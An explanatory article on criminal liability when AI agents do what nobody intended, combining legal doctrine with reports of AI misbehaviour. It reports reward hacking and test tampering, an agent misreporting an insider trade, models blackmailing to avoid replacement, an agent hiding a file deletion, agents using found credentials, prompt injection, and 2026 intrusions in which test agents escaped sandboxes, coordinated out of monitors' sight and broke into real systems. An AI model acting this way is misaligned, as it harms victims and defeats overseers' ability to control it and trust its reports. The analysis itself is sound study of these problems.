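# Criminal responsibility when an AI system acts beyond its developers' intentions

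## What criminal law means by an agent

Criminal responsibility for the unintended acts of AI systems is a problem in both criminal law and AI governance. It arises when an AI system does something that no developer, deployer or user intended and that would be a crime if a person had done it. The developer built the AI model, the deployer put it into service, and the user gave it the task; one company can be all three. A court has to decide whether any of them, or any individual working for them, committed an offence, and it may have to conclude that nobody did.

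AI agents have made this problem practical. An agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, code or payments. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, gives the example of booking a holiday. The user names the goal, and the agent splits it into steps, searches for hotels, books flights through a web browser and downloads the boarding passes. Nobody approves the individual steps, which makes the agent useful but also creates the legal problem.

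Judges apply rules made for people to AI systems. A conviction normally requires a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, and the rules on helping or instigating a crime assume that another human committed it. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for American practitioners, traces the difficulty to the premise of "a human agent who can be held responsible for wrongful acts". The meaning of "agent" therefore matters a good deal, and it differs between criminal law, contract law and computing.

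### The price-collection case

In a hypothetical case, a small firm tells an AI agent to collect its competitors' prices. One competitor's site blocks the agent. The agent finds a password in a public file, logs in with it and copies the competitor's customer list. The firm didn't ask for this, and the developer's rules forbid it, but the developer's tests had shown this behaviour in 3 of every 100 blocked tasks.

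If an employee of the firm had done this by hand, a prosecutor would have a straightforward case: the employee knowingly got into a computer without permission and took what was there. Here, those elements are split among the software, the firm and the developer. The software logged in. The firm wanted something from the competitor's site, but only prices. The developer had a figure for how often this sort of thing happens, but did not know that it would happen to this competitor. The facts do not establish whether the developer had told its customers about the tests, or whether anyone at the firm was watching the agent work.

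### Three meanings of one word

In criminal law an agent is a being that acts voluntarily, for reasons, and can answer for what it did. Statutes seldom use the word, but the idea is implicit in their rules about who can commit an offence, which the Commonwealth of Australia's *Criminal Code Act 1995* sets out more plainly than most. Conduct counts towards an offence only when it is voluntary, which the code defines as being "a product of the will" of the person engaging in it. A child under 10 is not criminally responsible for anything, and a child between 10 and 14 is responsible only if the prosecution proves that the child knew the conduct was wrong. Adults are not responsible if a mental impairment kept them from knowing what they were doing, knowing that it was wrong, or controlling it. A person outside these exclusions controls their own conduct, can understand that it is wrong and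 could have held back. Hörnle, in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, connects this idea of an agent to the German insistence on *Schuld*, or personal guilt, but she thinks the idea could be revised and suggests that a robot able to understand norms and adapt to them might one day qualify.

In agency law, a branch of private law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf. The standard American summary of the field, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, requires two persons: a principal, who agrees that the agent shall act for the principal and under the principal's control, and an agent, who agrees to do so. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of a boss who tells an assistant at three in the afternoon to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150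 courier although the post would have cost $75. The legal question, which does not involve guilt, is whether the assistant reasonably believed that the boss's instruction covered the more expensive option. If so, the assistant had authority, and the boss must reimburse the cost.

Computer scientists define an agent by how it chooses actions, without requiring consent or guilt. In the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig on which Desai and Riedl rely, a rational agent selects the action it expects to do best on its performance measure, given what it has perceived and its built-in knowledge. Robot vacuum cleaners and automated stock traders are agents under this definition, and so is an AI agent built on a language model, which has a far wider range of possible actions.

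The software in the price-collection case is an agent only in the computing sense. It is not a person, and it did not consent to act for the firm. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, explicitly says that an organisation can be an agent but a machine or computer program cannot, "even when serving an intermediary function". A criminal court cannot hold the software responsible either.

The distinction between these meanings of "agent" matters because people confuse them, as Air Canada did. In 2022 its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. When he took the airline to a civil tribunal in British Columbia, it replied that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. The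 argument treats software as an agent in the sense used in agency law, and then treats that agent as a person who can be blamed. Even if the chatbot were an agent in that sense, the argument would have done little to help the airline, because a principal is ordinarily bound by what an agent does with actual or apparent authority.

A milder version appears in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, where Krook (2026) quotes a dictionary definition of an agent as "a person who acts for or represents another", gives the example of a landlord and a real estate agent, and concludes that a user delegates authority to an AI agent in the same way. That conclusion leaves out the definition's requirement that an agent be a person. The comparison is a fair description of how people use the software, but it invites bad legal inferences on both sides. A prosecutor could argue that the firm authorised its agent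 to get the prices and so is responsible for whatever the agent did to get them, and the firm could answer that it is not responsible because the agent exceeded its authority. The scope of an agent's authority determines who must honour a deal but, apart from some special rules, chiefly for companies, it does not determine who is guilty of a crime. Guilt depends on what the accused did and had in mind. Krook draws neither inference, and later accepts that an AI agent has no personhood, no capacity to act in the legal sense and no guilty mind.

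The computing sense of "agent" can also be confused with the criminal law's, mostly because of the verbs used with it. When engineers say that an agent "decides" or "chooses", listeners assume it has a mind. Desai and Riedl object to this language because it could lead to software being treated as a legal person that shields its makers from liability. Their claim that software lacks agency altogether is stronger than the argument needs, because a judge need not decide what goes on inside a model to see that it cannot be put on trial.

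Calling the AI a tool does not clear up the confusion, because the label works well only where someone means to commit a crime. As Hörnle points out, it makes no difference whether a killer uses a gun or a reprogrammed automated weapon. In the price-collection case, the firm used the AI for something lawful and the AI did something else. Criminal law can also reach the person behind an act by treating whoever carried it out as an innocent agent, such as a child or a deceived courier whom someone uses to commit a crime. This too assumes that the person behind the act wanted it.

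### Who counts as a person

Only a person can commit an offence, and the law recognises two kinds of person. Human beings are natural persons. Companies and other incorporated bodies are legal persons, which own property, sign contracts and stand trial in their own name. A company can act and think only through people. According to the Law Commission, a company in England and Wales will generally be guilty only if the court can attribute to it the acts and state of mind of a relevant human being, or if a particular statute makes it answerable for an offence by someone associated with it.

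Being a person is therefore not the same as being an agent in the criminal law's sense. A five-year-old is a person with legal rights but cannot commit a crime. A company is also a person, and it can commit a crime, though it acts only through other people. An AI system is not a person, and the Law Commission says that because nobody can sue or prosecute it, the inquiry has to move to a natural or legal person behind it. In the price-collection case, that means the firm, its owner, the developer, and the developer's staff.

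### The conduct element

Every offence has a conduct element (*actus reus*), which is the act, omission or result that the offence forbids. The Australian code divides this element into conduct, the circumstances in which it occurs and the results that follow. In a simple offence of copying data from a computer without permission, logging in and copying are conduct, and the lack of permission is a circumstance. If the offence also required damage to the owner, that damage would be a result.

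The conduct must be voluntary. Under the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), a template from which many US states have borrowed, nobody is guilty without a voluntary act or a failure to do something he or she was physically able to do. This excuses a driver who has a seizure at the wheel or a sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp, but nearly everyone else meets the requirement. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, finds a more demanding idea behind the various national definitions, that conduct must have some social relevance and come from self-reflection and free will. On that view, an AI system cannot act. The statutory tests also exclude AI systems, since they refer to the will or the body of a person. New York's penal law, as the New York State Senate publishes it, defines an "act" as "a bodily movement".

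A login by software involves no bodily movement, so a New York prosecutor would have to look for a related act by a person. The firm's owner typed an instruction, and someone at the developer released the model after the tests. Both are voluntary acts, but neither is itself a break-in, so the prosecutor would have to connect them to it. The prosecutor could instead rely on an omission, since the developer did not correct the behaviour that its tests had found and the firm did not monitor its agent. But a failure to act is criminal only where the law imposes a duty to act, and it is far from obvious that any criminal statute required the firm to monitor its agent.

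### The four grades of fault

The fault element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind that an offence requires. Under section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, reprinted by Open Casebook, a person must have acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Australian law has nearly the same four grades, called intention, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

A person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. A boy who throws a stone at a window to break it intends the damage. Knowledge is awareness that something is so, or will be so in the ordinary course of events. A woman who buys a bicycle from a friend who has told her that he stole it knows that it is stolen, even if she wishes it were not. Recklessness means being aware of a substantial risk and taking it without justification. A driver who is late for work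 is reckless if he overtakes on a blind bend, realising that a car may be coming. Negligence doesn't require awareness of the risk. A man who lights a bonfire against his neighbour's fence on a dry, windy day is negligent even if it never occurs to him that the fire might spread, because a reasonable person would have realised that it might.

The line between recklessness and negligence will matter most for AI, because it depends on what someone actually realised. Many serious offences require at least recklessness. In Australia, if the legislature has named no fault element, the prosecution must prove intention for the conduct and at least recklessness for circumstances and results. Where negligence is enough, the person must have fallen so far short of the expected standard of care, and the risk must have been so high, that the conduct deserves criminal punishment. German and other continental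 lawyers define intention more broadly. Sachoulidou explains that it includes *dolus eventualis*, in which the offender foresees that the harm is likely and goes ahead regardless, so part of what an English or American lawyer would call recklessness counts there as intention. Some offences require no fault, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Part 2.2 The elements of an offence*, an Australian guide for practitioners, lists strict and absolute liability after the four grades of fault. A reasonable mistake of fact is a defence to strict liability but not to absolute liability.

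Criminal law assesses fault separately for each part of an offence. In the price-collection case, the firm's owner intended the agent to visit the competitor's site, but did not necessarily know, or even suspect, that it would use somebody else's password to get in.

The state of mind must also be a person's. A Law Commission discussion paper works through a hypothetical under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which makes it an offence to induce someone to enter an investment agreement by a statement that the maker knows to be false, or is reckless about. A company lets an AI system write and send all its messages to investors, and no employee reads them. The system learns that false statements about the company's products win more agreements, and makes them. Even if the company counts as the maker of the statements, it did not know that any were false. To prove recklessness,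 a prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware of a risk of false statements and took that risk unreasonably. The Law Commission thinks that this may be hard if the behaviour looked very unlikely beforehand. No court has ruled on the example. The result would presumably change if someone had given the directors a test report, such as the one the developer has in the price-collection case.

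Writers use the term "responsibility gap", which Andreas Matthias coined in 2004, for a harm that no one can fairly be held responsible for because no one controlled or could foresee what the machine did. The Law Commission prefers "liability gap" for the legal version. It says that many harms already go unpunished, and that a gap therefore calls for reform only if it defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability.

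### Principals and accessories

More than one person can be guilty of the same crime. The principal commits the offence, and an accessory helps or encourages the principal. The word "principal" is also confusing, because in agency law it means the person who gives the orders. If a shop owner sends an employee to burn down a rival's premises, the owner is the principal in agency law and the employee is the agent. In criminal law, the employee who lights the fire is the principal and the owner is an accessory.

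Under an English statute of 1861, anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures an offence can be tried and punished as a principal. Very little help is enough. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997), where the Court of Appeal said it would be enough for a husband to answer "oh goody" on hearing that another man planned to kill his wife. The mental requirement is stricter, since the accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know the facts that make it one. American federal law is similar. According to Just Security, aiding and abetting requires an affirmative act to further the crime and the purpose of seeing it succeed, so mere knowledge does not suffice. Convicting a helper can therefore require more fault than convicting the person who committed the crime. India and several other countries with related penal codes use the broader term abetment, which covers instigation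 and conspiracy as well as intentional help.

An accessory's guilt is derivative, meaning it depends on an offence by someone else. A court may convict the helper even if the principal has died, fled or never been found, but there must have been a principal. In the price-collection case, the firm gave the instruction and the developer supplied the means, which resembles helping with a break-in, but neither wanted one. The only possible principal is the software, which is not a person and so cannot commit an offence for anyone to have helped with.

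## How AI systems come to do what nobody intended

A court cannot convict the software, so the reason for its conduct matters mostly as evidence about the people involved. In the price-collection case, the agent may have used a stranger's password because its training had made such shortcuts likely, because a web page it visited contained an instruction to log in, or because someone at the firm typed such an instruction. The competitor suffers the same loss in each case, but the cause determines whose choices deserve scrutiny.

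### How training produces behaviour that nobody wrote

An ordinary program does what its programmer wrote, mistakes included. The language model inside an AI agent instead consists of billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it about people pursuing goals, honestly or dishonestly. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, usually many times each, and an automatic check scores the results. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make whatever the model did in its high-scoring attempts more likely.

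Training often checks only whether a model got the right result, and not how it did so. Suppose a model is trained to collect prices from a website that sometimes blocks visitors, and gets one point if the prices are right. Honest methods succeed in 40% of attempts, and a shortcut through somebody else's account succeeds in 90%. The shortcut averages 0.9 points against 0.4, so training makes it more common. If reviewers catch one shortcut in ten and give it no points, the average is still 0.81. They would have to catch about 56% of the shortcuts before honest methods scored higher, or a little over a quarter if the model lost a point for each one caught. These figures are invented, but they show how a developer can unintentionally train a model to take shortcuts by missing too many of them.

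Researchers call this reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), a test for coding agents, defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The training tasks, the checks and the records of what earned points are more useful to an investigator than searching the model for a line telling it to use strangers' passwords, because there is no such line.

Training also leaves a model with general tendencies, which show up in tasks that the training never included. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating can carry over to new problems even without further training. In its 17 experiments,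 20,111 agents built on six leading models shared a record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Vaid later gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on what it has recently read as well as on its training, and the deployer controls some of what it reads.

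### A permitted goal pursued by forbidden means

In most of the experiments, an AI agent pursues the goal someone gave it, but in a way that person had ruled out or would have. In an early demonstration in 2023, Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models, had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a stock trader for a fictional company that badly needed a good result. A colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger, and the model's instructions made clear that management disapproved of insider trading. In many runs the model bought the shares anyway, then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. Nobody had told it to do either. However, the researchers had arranged the pressure and the temptation, so the simulation proved that such conduct was possible but gave little evidence of how common it would be.

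Palisade Research, another testing group, later measured how often models cheat when told to win at chess against a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The older o1-preview attempted to tamper in 36% of 123 runs.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) set AI agents much harder problems. Its 898 tasks were built from real security flaws that software makers had already fixed. In each task, an agent received a description of one flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to turn the flaw into a working attack on an isolated copy of the software. It had to retrieve a secret code to prove that it had broken in. An AI judge then read the record of the run to see whether the agent had used the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 codes,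 90 of them without using the assigned flaw. Claude Mythos Preview retrieved 226, 69 of them without using it. In these cases, the agent had usually come across a more useful flaw close to the assigned one. More rarely, it gave up on the assigned flaw and searched for another.

The judging was fairly reliable. On 58 runs labelled by human experts, a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and a Claude judge agreed on 56. In both of its errors, Claude wrongly marked the agent as having used the assigned flaw. Only Claude judged the Mythos Preview runs, so the figure of 69 may be slightly too low.

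The agents in these 159 cases had permission to break into the target, so the results should not be read as simulated crimes. The agents got in by a different way from the one assigned, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign of capability. For an investigator, it shows that an agent given one method may use another. The developers had also switched off their safety filters for the experiment. With OpenAI's filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an attack in any of its attempts.

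*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is closer to the legal problem because it counts only actions that were outside a task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI tested attempted such actions. Common examples were searching the internet for the solution and attacking a system other than the target. More capable models did not attempt them more often, and AISI infers that a developer's training methods have a large influence on this behaviour.

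Anthropic's own tests support that inference. The company placed its models in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2. The agent in the price-collection case similarly found credentials left within reach. The difference between the models suggests that a developer can greatly reduce this behaviour without giving up capability, although the newest model's tendency to suspect a test makes its figure harder to interpret.

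The best comparison for everyday work is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking test covers 25 scenarios, and the company runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The table gives some of the results, and the last five are from Faisal.

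| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These estimates are rough. Faisal gives a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences in rank mean little. But chance cannot explain the gap between 1% and 60%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

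When an agent pursues a permitted goal by forbidden means, the developer, the deployer and the user have all made choices that mattered. The developer designed the training and its checks, and released the model knowing whatever its tests had found. The deployer decided which tools and passwords the agent could reach and which steps needed a person's approval. The user set the goal and could have ruled out some methods. In the price-collection case, the firm was both deployer and user, but it probably knew far less than the developer about how the agent behaves when a site blocks it.

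### A goal learned wrongly in training

Unlike the password, the customer list did not help the agent get the prices, and nobody had asked for it. Training may have rewarded agents for bringing back as much information as they could find, and so taught the model to gather data whether or not the task called for it. In that case, the fault lies in the goal the model learned as well as in the means it used.

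An investigator could look for signs of a wrongly learned goal by running the task again with the competitor's site unblocked. An agent that was only trying to get the prices should now collect them in the ordinary way and stop. If it still copies customer lists, a wrongly learned goal becomes more plausible. The investigator would need to use the same model version, instructions and tools, and repeat the test many times, because the same model can act differently on identical inputs.

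*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares an AI system with a wrongly learned goal to an employee who has learned a subtly wrong version of the employer's aims and passes every check until conditions change. The survey claims that no test before release can detect the problem, but this is true only because it defines the problem as one that appears after release and never under test. A real model with a wrongly learned goal might fail some tests and pass others, so it would take evidence to determine whether a better test would have exposed it.

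The best-known experiment in this area is Anthropic's June 2025 study of "agentic misalignment". The researchers gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and access to a fictional company's email. In some scenarios, the company changed direction or planned to replace the model. In one, the emails revealed that the executive behind the replacement was having an affair, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces passages of the study reporting that models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to engage in acts such as blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic added that it knew of no such case in real use at the time.

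Wrongly learned goals are only one possible explanation for these results. Some models may have been protecting the business goal the company had given them, which would make this another case of pursuing an assigned goal by forbidden means. Others acted to prevent their replacement even though it did not conflict with their instructions, which is harder to trace to anything a person asked for. The researchers had also removed most of the harmless options. They attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning", which describes the text the models wrote before acting. The experiment did not test whether anything behind that text resembles a guilty mind.

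When an AI system learns the wrong goal in training, the choices that mattered were mostly the developer's. A small firm deploying the system cannot inspect what it learned, but can decide how much access to give it. A deployer that trains the model further on its own data makes some of the same choices the developer made.

### Instructions planted by an outsider

A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish a command from a sentence that merely looks like one. An outsider can exploit this by placing an instruction where an agent will read it, a technique called indirect prompt injection. In the price-collection case, a third party who wanted the customer list could have planted an instruction on a page that the firm's agent was likely to visit.

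Models differ widely in how well they resist planted instructions. Faisal reports that in Gray Swan's tests, attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time when given 15 attempts. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, but they cheated more often than the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A low cheating rate is therefore no evidence that a model will resist planted instructions, and an investigator has to consider the two separately.

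The outsider who planted the instruction wanted the act to happen, which makes the case more like ordinary crime, if the police can find that person. The deployer chose to let the agent read pages written by strangers while the agent held passwords or could send data out. The developer decided how much to invest in making the agent resist planted instructions. Proof may depend on a copy of the page as the agent read it, since the outsider can remove the instruction afterwards.

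Agents can also pick up bad conduct from one another without an outsider's involvement. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The choice lies with the people who connect the agents and decide what they can read, although agents sometimes make connections that nobody planned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through a message board, although they were meant to be isolated, in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

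### Malfunctions and faulty setups

Some unintended acts are ordinary errors that do not advance the system's task. An agent may misread a page and change the wrong customer's account, or a bug in the program that carries out its commands may send a payment twice. An investigator would look for error messages, recent software updates and similar failures elsewhere. The choices that mattered were made by whoever wrote, tested and maintained the faulty part.

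A setup is faulty when people put an AI system in the wrong conditions, even if every component works as designed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models got into real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The people who could have acted differently were those who configured the tests, those who could have checked the connection, and those who ran the models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard practice in such tests.

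A faulty setup can also set off behavior that comes from training. AISI once misconfigured a test so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which triggered a security alert. Nothing leaked and no damage followed. AISI's error explains why the model was stuck, but not why it attacked the testing systems instead of reporting that the task was impossible. An investigator who looked only at the configuration error would miss the part of the explanation that lies in training.

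### Instructions that the system obeyed

The easiest step in an investigation is to read the instructions people gave the agent. If the firm's owner wrote "use any login you can find", the break-in was not unintended, and the owner's choice mattered most. But the owner's message may be only part of the record. Deployers often give an agent standing instructions that its users never see, and someone may have approved whole classes of action in advance through a setting chosen months earlier.

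Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a determined user can occasionally get past the refusal. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to obtain forbidden help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. A user who gets past the refusal intends the result, while the developer chose how strong to make the safeguard.

Vague instructions are harder to interpret. "Get me those prices today, whatever it takes" might be permission to break in, but it is more likely impatience. The agent's own explanation will rarely settle the matter. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often described it as allowed, possibly because of a genuine misunderstanding. The reasoning the models wrote while working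 was not much better as evidence, since it often did not mention the cheating.

Disputes of this kind may be common. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints that users posted publicly, and classes 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 6.6% as unauthorised access. An overeager agent typically does what the user asked and then more, so people can disagree about what the instruction covered. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI model classified them, and people whose agents behaved well had little reason to post. The reports indicate what kinds of trouble users notice, but not how often it occurs.

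### From the laboratory to real use

Tests are good for comparing models, because every model faces the same tasks. They can also isolate a cause, as Vaid did by changing only the label on a cheat. They are much less reliable as forecasts, because researchers choose situations likely to provoke misbehavior. The developer's rate in the price-collection case, 3 incidents per 100 blocked tasks, applies only when a site blocks the agent. If the firm runs 200 tasks in a year and sites block 20 of them, it should expect 0.6 incidents and has about a 46% chance of at least one. A developer with 1,000 such customers should expect about 600 incidents a year. All these figures assume that the laboratory rate holds in real use, and the 46% also assumes that each blocked task is independent of the others.

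The count may also be wrong. NIST, the US standards institute, used an AI tool to search records of earlier evaluations for cheating and had people confirm each case, but warned that the tool could have missed some. AISI also treats its figures as lower bounds. Efroni avoids part of the problem by building into each task a cheat that software can recognise. This should give a reliable count of the planted cheats, but not of cheats the researchers didn't anticipate.

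A deeper difficulty is that models often suspect they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic accepts this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during safety audits. In 43% of the records, an AI judge linked a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is a good one, because without that estimate nobody can say whether a rate of 3.1% in a sandbox understates or overstates the rate in real use.

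In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. This was a correlation in one scenario, but it suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is. A model can also mistake a real system for part of an exercise, which is a danger when its instructions describe a simulation, as they did in the four misconfigured tests. After such incidents became known, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

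## Establishing the facts: the intrusions of 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into computer systems that neither company had meant them to access. A person who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime in most countries. The agents were running in the companies' own training and testing, so each company was developer, deployer and user at once, and no customer's instruction can explain what happened. In that respect these cases are simpler than the price-collection case. A prosecutor would still have to establish what staff had asked the agents to do, which protections staff had removed, and what problems they had already seen.

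### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the set of 898 hacking tasks described earlier, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. METR found that the instructions told each agent it would fail if it got in by any route other than the assigned flaw. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software packages through an internal service that could reach the internet.

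According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI ran the agents without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, the standing instructions its products carry, or the second model that reviews risky actions. The filters were off because the test was supposed to measure the most that the models could do, and filters would have hidden it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's monitors, which read what a model writes as it works, did not cover these tests. That is harder to justify than turning off the filters, since a monitor that only watches would not have spoiled the measurement. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on other work, particularly its staff's use of coding agents.

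The table combines the dates in OpenAI's two August accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents got onto the internet through the package service and used it to leave one another notes | An internal team saw an agent using the notes and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity in the research network | Staff on call traced it to ExploitGym agents and advised that the test need not stop |
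| 5 July | The package service had failed the night before | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, and closed the route |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | The leaders of the response had not grasped what the agents' message board meant |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet by a new route, then broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker | OpenAI learned of the intrusion, but not of its own part in it |
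| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate | Staff connected their agents with the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted its involvement publicly | |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers, took passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board took part. The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and stored files in a stranger's account at a service that OpenAI does not name.

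Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events. Most of the actions failed, so this figure does not measure the damage. Fortune (2026) reports a later count of 17,600. It also reports Hugging Face's account that whenever the agent sent the cloud provider a destructive command, it requested only a simulation. An investigator has to separate the attempts from the actions that took or changed something, because many offences depend on that difference.

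Attribution took nine days from the first break-in. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were or which model they used, and it reported the matter to law enforcement. It supposed the attacker had either got around a commercial model's safeguards or used an unrestricted model. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords after the attack, and its investigators had come across the address of OpenAI's package service and the account where the agents had stored the files. The match depended on the two companies having kept separate logs and being willing to compare them.

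Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. This is a victim's opinion about OpenAI's purpose, and it does not settle whether anyone at OpenAI took an unjustified risk.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which began on 23 July. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic notified them on 27 July, although it had not managed to reach one of them when it published its account three days later. The two that it did reach had not noticed anything. (Its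 later assessment, discussed in the previous section, covers four tests.)

Irregular, a company that builds security tests, had supplied the test environment, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the internet connection open. Anthropic instructed the models to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. It wrongly told them that they had no internet access, and did not say where they could look.

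In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 got into the real company's systems in four separate runs and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose passwords the model then used to gain further access. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

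The people who set up these tests intended an attack on a target that did not exist, but they were mistaken about a circumstance, whether the models could reach anyone else. An investigator would therefore concentrate on who was supposed to check the connection, what each company had told the other, and whether anyone had reason to suspect that the models could reach others. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connection beforehand or watching the logs during the tests would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

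### The Medicare portal and later disclosures

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates of the Australian case from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

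By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident after reviewing past runs. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until another 29 days had passed, at 2.42 am on 10 September. It sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an address for public tip-offs, and the agency's staff found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

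According to that email, the model had read some of the portal's internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in late September, he also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, writes that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems. The finding of "no evidence" depends on how thorough the first search was, and OpenAI did that search itself. An Australian investigator would want the portal's own logs, if they had been kept since June.

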